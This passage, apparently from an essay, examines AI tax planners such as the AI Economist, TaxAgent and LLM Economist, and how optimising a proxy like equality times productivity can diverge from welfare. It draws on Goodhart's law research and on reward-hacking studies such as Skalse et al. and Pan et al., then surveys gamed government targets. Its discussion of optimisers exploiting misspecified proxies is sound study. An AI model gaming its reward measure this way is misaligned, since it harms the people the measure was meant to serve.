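In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested taxes on Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played a five-minute version of the game. Players could not trade because the researchers found no trading interface that was usable enough. Only building counted as effort. Everyone received $5 plus a bonus proportional to their utility, so working too hard for too few coins reduced their bonus. Pay averaged $11.26 for about half an hour.

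Zheng and colleagues used one fixed tax schedule from the simulations, so the planner did not learn from these players. They chose the schedule from among learned models that had matched or beaten the other taxes in simulation, and called it the "Camelback" because of its shape. They divided its bracket boundaries by three because people earned less than the simulated agents.

The two main results come from different groups of games. In the first, with 58 participants in 51 games, the product was about the same under the Camelback as under the Saez and American taxes, and significantly higher than with no tax. In the second, with 51 participants in 60 games, inverse-income-weighted utility was significantly higher under the Camelback than under any of the three alternatives.

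A tax schedule from a planner trained on the product did better on utility than on the product itself. Zheng and colleagues add that the Camelback was competitive with the Saez tax on both measures in simulation too. This is limited evidence against the fear that maximising the product must harm the people in the simulation.

The test was also an easy one for the product, because people could not trade and only building took effort, which left fewer ways to work hard for little reward. Some players made the results noisier by blocking others' access to materials or trapping them in corners, which the simulated agents had not learned to do.

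The analysis also has weaknesses. To remove games with connection failures and inactive players, Zheng and colleagues dropped 14 of the 125 games in which players produced fewer than 1,000 coins in total. But output is one of the two factors in the score, so this rule could also remove games in which a tax had discouraged work. Their test of the product treated each participant as a separate observation, although the four people in a game share one score. In the second set of games they compared whole groups of players, which is a sounder method.

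### Language models as planners and taxpayers

Newer projects replace reinforcement learning with language models, which have already learned something about how people and tax systems behave. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months. A language model played each household, which had a name, age, city and job, and decided every month how willing it was to work and how much of its money to spend. Another language model set the taxes.

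Wang and colleagues gave the planner everyone's income and wealth, the previous tax rates, and recent figures for equality and productivity, then asked for the tax rates it considered best for society. They did not tell it to maximise equality multiplied by productivity, but they judged the results by that product. They present the language model as a way to avoid contentious calculations of social welfare, but their evaluation depends on such a calculation.

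By that measure, TaxAgent did about as well as the Saez and American taxes for the first 40 months and better after that. Wang and colleagues give no figure for the lead. The result was broadly similar with two other language models as planner, although the score dipped after month 100 with GPT-4o.

In one sample prompt, the planner moves from the American rates to 10, 15, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 per cent. This is a conventional progressive schedule in round numbers, unlike the AI Economist's hump-shaped one. The planner may have relied more on common opinion about taxes than on what it learned from the simulation, though one example isn't enough to tell.

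The free market had the lowest productivity in TaxAgent's simulation, but always had the highest in the AI Economist. Introducing some tax in TaxAgent therefore improved both halves of the score, equality and productivity, without the usual trade-off between them. Wang and colleagues regard this as a sign of realism, but it also makes the planner's task easier.

"Productivity" here means households' average wealth, which includes savings and interest. If a household spends less on essential goods and saves the money, its measured productivity rises, although its standard of living may have fallen. The AI Economist's agents had nothing to buy except materials, so its score did not have this problem.

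Wang and colleagues checked for side effects. Inflation under TaxAgent was stable at about 8 per cent, higher than under the Saez tax, and unemployment was between 2 and 5 per cent. But the households have no utility function, so the experiment can't show whether their well-being rose or fell with the score. The unemployment figure can't show this either, because any drop in work counts as a bad outcome, even when a household would rather have the free time.

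In the other project, *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) reject income as the objective. They simulated up to 100 workers with skills based on American census data, and their planner maximised a weighted sum of the workers' utilities. They argue that the best tax depends on quantities, such as the value of extra consumption, that only make sense in terms of utility. They also say that all research on optimal taxation since Mirrlees has used utility-based objectives. That claim is too strong, since the work on poverty and polarisation in the previous section uses income-based ones.

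For their main result, Karten and colleagues say in their abstract that the planner improves on the Saez tax, but in their list of contributions they say that it reaches similar welfare. They also found that the planner reached only 62 per cent of the best achievable welfare when each tax year lasted eight steps, compared with 90 per cent when it lasted 128. In the short years, the planner was reacting to workers who had not yet finished responding to its last change.

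In one version of the simulation, a worker also loses utility when a language model judges that the worker's character would be dissatisfied with the taxes. One character is an entrepreneur who regards higher taxes as a punishment for success. This makes approval of the taxes a proxy for well-being within the utility-based objective. The planner can then raise measured well-being by setting taxes that people with these opinions approve of, whether or not the taxes make their lives better.

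Taken literally, the formula printed by Karten and colleagues can also reward a planner for making everybody poorer, because it divides each worker's utility by their income before tax and its weights do not have to add up to a fixed total. If everyone earns 100 coins and values money as the AI Economist's agents do, each person contributes about 0.44 to the score. If everyone's income falls to 50, each contributes about 0.50, even before counting the effort saved. Nothing suggests that Karten and colleagues' planner exploited this, since the distribution of income before tax stayed stable during the run. The AI Economist's version avoids the problem because its weights always add up to 1.

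## How optimisation separates a welfare metric from welfare

The AI Economist's experiments do not show whether a planner that raises the product of equality and productivity also lowers the agents' well-being. Work on Goodhart's law since 2018 gives conditions under which it would.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial one requires somebody to game the measure, and several can operate at once.

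### Luck in the winning schedule

In the regressional mechanism, a planner that picks the tax schedule with the highest score favours schedules that are good for people, but also schedules whose scores happen to overstate how good they are. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about artificial agents, compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

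Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.8 with well-being, both are normally distributed, and the planner picks the best of 1,000 unrelated schedules. Judged by its score, the winner's well-being is on average about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean. Its actual well-being is about 2.6 above, and the difference is due to luck. A planner that could observe well-being directly would reach about 3.2, so choosing by score still achieves 80 per cent of the possible gain.

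Wood and stone appear at random in Gather-Trade-Build, so a schedule can score well because of a good map. This part of the luck is easy to remove by rerunning the schedule on fresh maps. Rerunning doesn't remove the other part, the gap between coins and well-being, because a schedule that overworks people will do so every time. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest of the four effects to deal with, because a statistician can discount high scores in advance. In the example, the right discount is 36 per cent, which corrects the planner's expectations but doesn't change which schedule comes first.

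### Scores beyond the usual range

The extremal mechanism arises when a measure tracks the goal within the observed range, but the search moves outside that range. The flat-tax model from earlier is an example. If everybody is identical and the elasticity of income is 1, equality is always 1 and the score per person is k, the share of earnings that people keep. Effort reduces well-being by k²/2, so well-being is k − k²/2.

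| Share of earnings kept | Score | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 1 (no tax) | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 (50% subsidy) | 1.50 | 0.375 |
| 2 (100% subsidy) | 2.00 | 0 |

For tax rates between 0 and 100 per cent, a higher score always means higher well-being, so an economist who had studied only taxes would find that the score ranked every rate correctly. Once the planner can subsidise work, each further rise in the score lowers well-being.

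Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. The same formula holds throughout, but the term that causes the problem is small in the observed region. Effort cancels 5 per cent of the value of income at k = 0.1 and all of it at k = 2. They distinguish model insufficiency from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes at some threshold, such as an income below which people cannot buy enough food. The product has no such threshold, because its rank weights do not depend on how poor the poorest person is.

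### Equality without its usual company

Equality may also be a proxy for something else, such as trust. Suppose that more equal countries have more trusting citizens because honest institutions cause both equality and trust. A planner that equalises coins through taxes raises the measure without changing the institutions, so trust may not rise. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form of the causal mechanism metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who changes pupils' marks without teaching them anything.

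*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but a model doesn't become more informative just by learning to write longer answers.

Two other forms are less obvious. If good schools narrow gaps in skill, which in turn narrows gaps in pay, then pay gaps are evidence of how good the schools are. They stop being evidence once a government fixes pay by decree. Improving a cause that the measure shares with its target also weakens the measure. If honest institutions raise both equality and trust, then once every country has them, the remaining differences in equality come from other sources and are weaker evidence of trust. People may be much better off, but raising equality further would no longer be a good way to raise trust.

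This matters to a designer who included equality in the metric because of what usually accompanies it, but not to somebody who values equal shares for their own sake.

### Taxpayers and planners as adversaries

In the adversarial mechanism, someone with different aims exploits the measure. The simulated agents that bunched their income exploited the tax schedule in this way. People can also distort the score itself. Suppose four people hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, and the richest registers 15 coins in the poorest person's name to stay out of a high tax bracket. The records now show 25, 20, 30 and 25, and the score rises from 66.7 to 90, although the richest person still controls 40 coins.

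Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India. The British authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people began to breed the snakes.

Whether the planner counts as an adversary depends on who the regulator is. A schedule that raises the score by exhausting people is an extremal failure if the planner is the regulator. If the regulator is instead the designer, who rewards the planner for raising the score, then the planner is a separate agent and the same schedule fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of an adversarial failure, even if the planner has no hostile intention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserved the term for a model that actively manipulates its measure. It did not expect this from the models of 2022, but warned that its results might not hold for more capable ones.

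### The tail of the error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn the question into a short equation:

measure = goal + error.

If the error in a measure is independent of the goal, the result of selecting strongly for high scores on the measure depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Very large errors are almost impossible under a normal distribution but only uncommon under a power law.

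An original calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that well-being is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 across the available schedules, and compare three kinds of error with the same standard deviation, 0.087. In each case the score's correlation with well-being is 0.96. With the power law used here, an error twice as large is eight times rarer, however large it already is. The table gives the average well-being of the schedules that the planner keeps:

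| Schedules kept, by score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

A schedule chosen at random has an average well-being of 0.50. With normal errors, harder selection keeps helping. With exponential errors, it stops helping but does no damage. With power-law errors, it undoes almost all of the earlier progress. If m is the lowest score that the planner accepts, the average well-being in the last column is

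m ÷ (2m − 1)

for any m of at least 1.1, and this falls towards 0.5 as m rises.

No schedule has a well-being above 1, so a score of 5 must include an error of at least 4. Under the power law, an error of 5 is about half as likely as an error of 4, so a terrible schedule is about half as likely as an excellent one to score above 5. At that level, the score barely distinguishes between them. Moderate selection works because ordinary errors are too small to lift a bad schedule into the top tenth.

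El-Mhamdi and Hoang also examine goals with thick tails. If the goal's tail is thicker than the error's, the measure becomes more reliable at very high scores, because those scores then usually come from options that are exceptionally good.

They offer a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, that share is about half, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is only a rough guide. In the example above, a planner following it would stop at the top 30 per cent, but average well-being keeps improving until roughly the top 8 per cent.

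Nobody has measured the tail of the error for equality multiplied by productivity. An agent in Gather-Trade-Build has only 1,000 steps in which to exert itself, so the error can't follow a true power law, which has no maximum. But a planner choosing among 1.8 billion schedules could still run into trouble if the error resembled a power law over the range its search reaches.

### When the error depends on the goal

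The independence assumption fits the product poorly, because much of the difference between the score and well-being is effort, which lowers well-being. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without independence, if the largest errors occur with the worst outcomes, selecting on the measure can lower the average value of the goal without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The measure of the user's satisfaction was accurate except that it underestimated how strongly past content shapes the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure's correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure had a true satisfaction score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version available. They call the example suggestive rather than compelling evidence, but it resembles taxation in that taxes also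 change the people whose behaviour determines the score.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. For a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with averages of zero, they find that the average value of the goal among options scoring above a high threshold m is about

(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c) × m,

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is the covariance between them.

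Suppose a score is the sum of well-being and an error, both normally distributed and uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.5. Each extra point on the selection threshold then raises the selected group's average well-being by about 0.67 points. As the threshold rises, the correlation between score and well-being within the group fades towards zero, but average well-being still rises without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, and they prove that the result is always benign when well-being and the error are both normal and well-being varies more than the error.

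If the condition on the variances fails, raising the threshold can lower well-being. For example, when a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the formula gives −0.25, so well-being falls by a quarter of a point for each point added to the threshold. For taxes, this would mean that the score's errors vary more across schedules than well-being does, and that the score overrates the worst schedules. This could happen with a set of schedules that raise incomes mainly by making people work harder, even though none of the errors has a thick tail.

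In the other example, the goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and large errors are more likely when the goal is low. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum, at a rate that depends on b, which here is higher when the error's tail is thinner. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the threshold is 10, the goal's average is about 0.01 when b is 3 and 0.001 when b is 4. The thinner tail does more harm because of how this example ties the error to the goal, so a designer can't judge a measure by its error's tail alone.

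The two papers use "weak" and "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the effect strong if the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top options. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call it strong only if the goal falls to its minimum, and weak if the goal gets stuck below its maximum. The effect in the table's power-law column is strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one.

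Optimising a metric can reduce welfare even when there are only two options. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward as a weighted average of true quality and a spurious feature, and includes a two-point example in which optimising the reward lowers true quality. Similarly, suppose a simulated society chooses between two tax schedules using a score that is 80 per cent well-being and 20 per cent visible wealth. A schedule with 0.6 for well-being and 0 for visible wealth scores 0.48. One with 0.5 for well-being and 1 for visible wealth scores 0.60, so the society chooses it despite its lower well-being.

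### Leaving out effort

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a measure that omits something people value. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another.

They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, it will have driven every omitted attribute to its minimum. As long as some of an omitted attribute remains, the machine can trade it for more of an attribute that counts. A second theorem says when this leaves the person worse off than any level one cares to name. It needs two conditions:

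- Pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to each attribute are enough for this, under some technical assumptions.
- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

In the AI Economist's score, the omitted attribute is freedom from labour. Under the earlier formula, earning k coins takes k²/2 units of effort, and well-being is coins minus effort. The machine now makes the person earn as much as possible. If effort has no upper limit, well-being falls without limit. If the person can exert at most 8 units, they earn 4 coins and their well-being is −4. With a limit of 2 units, they earn 2 coins and their well-being is 0. With a limit of half a unit, they earn 1 coin and their well-being is 0.5, the best possible. The proxy is the same in every case, and the harm depends on how far the omitted attribute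 can fall.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine can reallocate resources in any physically possible way, but a tax planner has to work through people's choices. In Gather-Trade-Build, tax rates lie between 0 and 100 per cent and nobody owes more than they earned, so an agent can always stop working and keep its share of the revenue. If the agents have learned to act in their own interest, their utility can't fall below that of someone who does nothing. This floor is low, but it means that the "without limit" part of the theorem doesn't apply. Fines and poll taxes, as in the earlier examples, remove the floor.

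### Is any proxy safe for every policy?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true objective hackable if there are two policies, P and Q, such that P does better on the proxy and Q does better on the true objective. A policy here is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and it may include random choices. The definition doesn't depend on how the optimiser works.

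"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if the planner can use any policy, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or in the trivial case where one of the two rates every policy the same. Limiting the planner to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help.

For a score to be safe against every lottery between policies, it must get the sizes of the differences in well-being right, as well as the order of the policies. Suppose three tax schedules have scores of 0, 50 and 100, and well-being of 0, 80 and 100. The score ranks them correctly. But a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the best schedule and a 40 per cent chance of the worst has an average score of 60, which beats the middle schedule's 50. The lottery's average well-being is also 60, which is below the middle schedule's 80.

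With a finite list of policies, a proxy can be imperfect and still safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans three rooms of equal importance. Rewarding it for only two of them is safe, because no plan that does better on those two is worse overall. Rewarding it for only one is unsafe, because the robot then scores higher for cleaning that room than for cleaning the other two. They claimed that any finite list containing policies with different effects has an imperfect but safe proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this also requires that the policies' effects, measured by how often each policy leads to each action in each situation, not all lie on a single line. The correction is minor and leaves the main theorem intact.

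The AI Economist's fixed tax schedules form a finite list, so some imperfect but safe proxy probably exists for them, but equality multiplied by productivity may not be one. That product appears to fail if the true objective is inverse-income-weighted utility, because the two measures ranked the American and Saez taxes in opposite orders in several simulated worlds.

Skalse and colleagues call the hackability test "arguably too strict". A metric fails if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if no optimiser would ever move from one to the other. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the one that optimisation produces and a reference policy. For taxes, the equivalent question would be whether the learned schedule leaves people better off than the one it replaces, which is much closer to what a government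 needs to know.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the problem to the simulation itself. Even with a perfect objective, a policy that does better in a simulated world may do worse in the real one. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, and in this setting a small set does not guarantee safety in general either. A designer who replaced the product with a flawless measure of well-being would still need to know whether simulated taxpayers respond as real ones do.

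### A pandemic planner that ignored politics

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as optimisers become more capable. One of their four environments was a simulated pandemic in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the planner received test results and could tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions, which had five levels. The true objective combined public health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy left out political cost.

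Pan and colleagues trained planners with neural networks of different sizes. The larger networks did better on the proxy because they imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But they restricted people's lives when there were few visible signs of infection, which the true objective penalises as politically damaging. The true score fell as the networks grew, with one abrupt drop. Testing more people, which gave the planner more accurate information, also tended to lower the true score slightly.

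This is a close parallel to the omitted labour term, since better optimisation made the omission more damaging. But the result depends on how Pan and colleagues valued political cost. The larger networks' policy led to fewer patients in intensive care and lighter restrictions on average, so a public health official might conclude that the "true" objective was the one at fault.

Across all four environments, Pan and colleagues tried nine faulty proxies. Five led to lower true scores, and in four of those the drop was sudden. The other four did no harm, including one from the same pandemic simulation that gave too little weight to health. Most of the proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true objective, so a strong correlation did not guarantee safety. The networks were small by later standards, and nine hand-made proxies can't show how often a typical one fails.

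### When a rough metric is good enough

Most measures people use are rough, and many are useful. The formal results suggest that a rough metric should work if its errors have thin tails and vary less than the goal does, or if the goal has a thicker tail than the errors do. It should also work if the optimiser makes only small changes and the metric includes what matters most at the margin. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this last point for an optimiser that doesn't waste resources. In the example with effort, a person who earns less than 1 coin gains more from earning slightly more than they lose in effort, so raising a proxy that counts only coins also raises their welfare until they earn 1 coin.

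The flat-tax model can test the money score directly. With a pre-tax Gini index of 0.4, a planner can raise the rank-weighted utility score above its no-tax level. The table gives the share of the largest possible gain in that score that a planner achieves by maximising the money score instead. These are also original calculations.

| Elasticity of income | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
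| 0.1 | Almost 100% |
| 0.25 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.67 | 0% |
| 1 | Worse than no tax |

At an elasticity of 0.25, the tax rate that maximises the money score is 11.5 percentage points below the rate that maximises well-being. Choosing it lowers well-being very little, because well-being changes slowly near its peak. If people respond this weakly to taxes, leaving out effort is a reasonable simplification.

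The case for simplicity disappears at higher elasticities. Zheng and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.87 for their four-agent world. At that value, with the AI Economist's rank weights, the money score yields about 55 per cent of the possible gain in a society of four and none of it in a society of ten.

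## How governments' targets have been gamed

People can game a government's target by reporting false figures, by changing what they do so that a true figure looks better, or by neglecting what the target doesn't measure. An auditor can catch false figures but will usually miss neglect. It is often hard to tell how much of the damage the target caused, even in the case that gave Goodhart's law its name.

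### British money targets

In the early 1970s many central banks chose to control inflation by steering the money supply. Each picked the measure of money that had followed national income most closely. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, and those for the chosen measures had done so most severely. That year, Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when the authorities try to use it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

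The pattern Goodhart noticed also has a statistical explanation. If a central bank chooses whichever of several measures best fit past data, that good fit is partly due to luck, so it should weaken more than the fit of the other measures even if nobody responds to the target.

Britain published its first monetary target in July 1976, a year after Goodhart's remark. In *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, Hotson (2010) describes what followed, which he saw as a junior economist at the Bank of England. The main target was for £M3, roughly cash plus sterling bank deposits. The Labour government aimed for growth of 9–13 per cent a year. In 1980 the Conservatives announced target ranges that would fall from 7–11 per cent to 4–8 per cent by 1983/84.

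The ratio of national income to broad money then began to fall. According to *Financial change and broad money*, a lecture that the Governor of the Bank of England gave in October 1986, national income had grown faster than broad money for most of the period from the war to 1979. After 1980 the ratio fell by about 4 per cent a year. Anyone who assumed in 1980 that it would stay constant would have overestimated national income six years later by more than a quarter.

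The government met only two of its six annual targets for £M3, and one of those only after raising the target range. Inflation nevertheless fell from over 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. Hansard (1986), the record of Parliament, records a peer asking what ministers would do about broad money growing at 18 per cent a year. In the March 1987 Budget, the Chancellor kept a target for narrow money and cited the Governor's lecture as a reason for caution about setting one for broad money (Hansard, 1987).

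Some of this was a response to controls on money. The Bank had limited how fast banks' balance sheets could grow, but once the government abolished exchange controls in 1979, banks and their customers could avoid the limit by doing business offshore. The authorities then tried selling more government bonds than they needed to finance the deficit, which drained deposits from the banks. Critics alleged that this made it profitable for company treasurers to borrow by issuing bills and put the proceeds on deposit. Such "round-tripping" raises both lending and £M3 without anyone spending more. Hotson's group at the Bank spent a great deal of time trying to work out how much was happening.

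The Governor, however, mostly blamed deregulation and competition. Banks moved into mortgages, building societies competed for savings, and depositors earned better interest, so people and firms had good reasons to hold more money. Household debt rose from about 40 per cent of annual income to almost 70 per cent. Most of these changes could have happened without a target.

Two comparisons support him. The Treasury refused to make M1, a narrower measure, a target in the late 1970s, but the Bank's equations for it also broke down in the early 1980s, partly because banks began paying interest on current accounts. Germany and Switzerland also targeted money but had more success. If pressure on a measure were enough to break it, the relationships they relied on should have collapsed too.

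The Governor said that officials chose the target because they believed the relationship between money and incomes was reasonably stable. Hotson replies that the Bank never had a usable equation for £M3, and that colleagues said so in an internal note in 1977. He argues that the target was a way to restrain government spending. If he is right, the British case is a weak example of Goodhart's law, because there was less of a regularity to destroy than the story suggests.

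Goodhart himself favoured the targets. Hotson remembers him arguing that politicians almost always want to delay a rise in interest rates, and that a published target would help counteract this. An unreliable measure can still be useful if the alternative is a decision-maker with a known bias.

### The Lucas critique and Campbell's law

The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, is one of two ideas closely related to Goodhart's law. It concerns predictions of a policy's effects. If firms have hired more people in the past when inflation was unexpectedly high, a government might create inflation to raise employment. Firms and workers will then come to expect the inflation, and the extra hiring will disappear. The old relationship depended on how people formed their expectations, which depended on the old policy. It breaks down even though nobody is trying to meet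 a target or distort a statistic.

Goodhart says that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is more general, because it also covers the authorities. A government that has set a target wants to be seen to meet it, so it may change its own behaviour or ignore manipulation by the people it regulates.

Campbell's law comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote in the 1970s about social statistics such as exam results. He argued that the more a statistic influences decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. The claim about distortion goes further than Goodhart's law. When a school teaches to the test, the scores become a worse measure of what pupils know, and the pupils may also learn less.

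Zheng and colleagues claimed in 2021 that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its agents adapt to each tax policy. The claim is largely right inside the simulation, because the planner doesn't have to predict behaviour under new taxes from behaviour under old ones.

The claim is much weaker as a statement about real economies. The usual answer to Lucas is to model things that policy doesn't change, such as preferences and technology, and derive behaviour from those. Zheng and colleagues do this, but they have to assume which things stay fixed. Every agent has the same utility formula under every tax, and skills don't change during a run. If high taxes discouraged people from training, or changed how they felt about work, the simulated agents would not respond as people do.

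The agents also choose from a fixed list of actions, which doesn't include setting up a company or inventing a new kind of bank account. Some of the most important responses in Britain were innovations like these, such as interest-bearing current accounts, which changed what counted as money. Zheng and colleagues also consider only rational behaviour. Co-adaptation therefore answers Lucas's critique for the simulated society, but for a real one the problem remains in the assumptions about what people want and what they can do.

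### Growth figures where officials answer for them

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the closest real-world counterpart of the AI Economist's productivity, and governments have reasons to exaggerate it. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night. Brightness rises with economic activity and is hard to fake.

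Using data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, he compared how much reported GDP grows for a given increase in light in democracies and in autocracies. He found that the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies, and he estimates that they overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, a country that really grew by 2 per cent reports 2.7 per cent. If it did this for 20 years, it would overstate the size of its economy by about 15 per cent.

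The evidence is indirect, because autocracies might produce less light per unit of output for reasons other than exaggeration. Martinez allowed for differences in economic structure and level of development, and the gap remained. The timing of the gap is more convincing evidence. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018), reported that the gap is larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid. A government has less reason to exaggerate while it receives aid because its country is poor.

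The gap also depends on who can check the figures. In a Harris School of Public Policy *Q&A*, Martinez says that autocracies exaggerate public investment and government consumption but not trade, because other countries can compare trade figures with their own. Differences in how countries use lighting would not easily explain that pattern. Even so, 35 per cent is an average across many governments and doesn't measure how far any one of them has lied.

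In China, superiors judged local officials partly on economic growth, and some governments reported false figures. In January 2017 the province of Liaoning admitted that local governments had falsified fiscal data between 2011 and 2014. A year later Inner Mongolia said that about 40 per cent of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist.

Li Keqiang, later China's premier, already doubted GDP figures in 2007, when he was party secretary of Liaoning. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, he said they were "for reference only" and that he preferred indicators such as electricity use. Those indicators were useful partly because officials' careers didn't depend on them. If Beijing had promoted officials for electricity use, local governments would have had a reason to waste it. Night lights, too, are a good check on GDP as long as nobody sets a target for them.

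### Inequality figures that depend on definitions

A Gini index can change a lot even when everyone reports their income truthfully. In 2006, Norway introduced a tax on shareholders' dividends above a normal return on their shares. Business owners knew the tax was coming, so they paid themselves unusually large dividends in 2005 and afterwards kept more of their profits inside their companies. In the tax records, the top 1 per cent's share of income roughly halved between 2005 and 2006.

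Very little of that fall was a real loss to the rich, who still owned the companies and the profits in them. Annette Alstadsæter and colleagues later counted company profits as shareholders' income, even when the company had not paid them out. By that measure, top incomes after the reform were much higher than those on personal tax returns. The returns could all have been accurate, because the reform led owners to leave profits in their companies, where they did not count as personal income.

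After the United States reformed its tax system in 1986, many owners reorganised their businesses so that profits appeared on their personal tax returns instead of in a company's accounts. Part of the later rise in measured top incomes therefore came from a change in where people reported their income.

Economists still disagree about how much American inequality has risen. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the top 1 per cent received about 20 per cent of national income before tax in the mid-2010s, roughly twice their share in 1980. Gerald Auten and David Splinter put the figure at about 14 per cent and find little change since the 1960s once they count taxes and government transfers.

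Both teams start from tax returns. One of their largest differences is how they allocate income that people did not report to the tax authorities, which must be assigned to someone for the total to match national income. Piketty, Saez and Zucman assign much of it in proportion to reported income, so a large part goes to people with the highest incomes. Auten and Splinter rely on tax audits, which they interpret as showing that more of it went to people with lower incomes. The teams also treat retirement income and government spending differently. A government that wants a better equality score could choose whichever of these respectable methods produces one, although the differences themselves are not manipulation.

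For the product, the size of this disagreement is easy to work out. When the top group is small,

1 − Gini ≈ (1 − top group's income share) × (1 − Gini among everyone else).

Using a top share of 20 per cent instead of 14 per cent lowers the first factor from 0.86 to 0.80. If inequality among everyone else is the same in both cases, equality falls by about 7 per cent, and so does equality multiplied by output. A planner that accepted a 7 per cent loss of output for a 7 per cent gain in equality could be giving up that output for a gain that only reflects a difference between two research teams' estimates.

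### The Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked about 190 economies by how easy it was to start and run a company. Each economy's score combined measures of areas such as permits, taxes and contract enforcement. The ranking got a lot of attention, and governments set out to climb it.

India's government said it wanted to reach the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Some of the reforms were real, but the index covered only Delhi and Mumbai and assessed procedures for a standardised, mostly hypothetical firm. The government could therefore raise India's rank by improving procedures for that kind of firm in those two cities, even if businesses elsewhere noticed no difference.

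The World Bank suspended its Doing Business index in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data, and abolished it in September 2021. The law firm WilmerHale concluded that bank staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior leaders, while the bank was asking its member governments for more capital. That edition ranked China 78th, which the bank later corrected to 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the bank's chief executive and by then ran the International Monetary Fund, disputed WilmerHale's conclusions about her role.

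A change of seven places is small, and the bank's review found irregularities for only four countries, but that was enough to end a project that had run for almost two decades. Goodhart thought the Lucas critique left out cases like this, in which the people who calculate a measure have their own reasons to adjust it. A composite index gives them many ways to do this, because a small change to one of its dozens of inputs can move a country past several others with similar scores.

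### Waiting times in English hospitals

England's National Health Service made real improvements under the targets set for it in the early 2000s, but it also gamed them substantially. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror". From 2001, each health organisation received a published star rating based on about 50 measures, and managers of organisations that did badly risked public shame and dismissal. A few key targets, mainly for waiting times, mattered most.

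Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached only 40 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. By early 2003, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent in that time.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had the same kind of health service as England, but without the star ratings. In March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, according to official figures. In the other three countries, between 10 and 22 per cent of those on the waiting list had waited that long, and their figures had not generally been improving.

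Bevan and Hood collected evidence of gaming from official inquiries, surveys and research:

| Type | What happened | Size |
|---|---|---|
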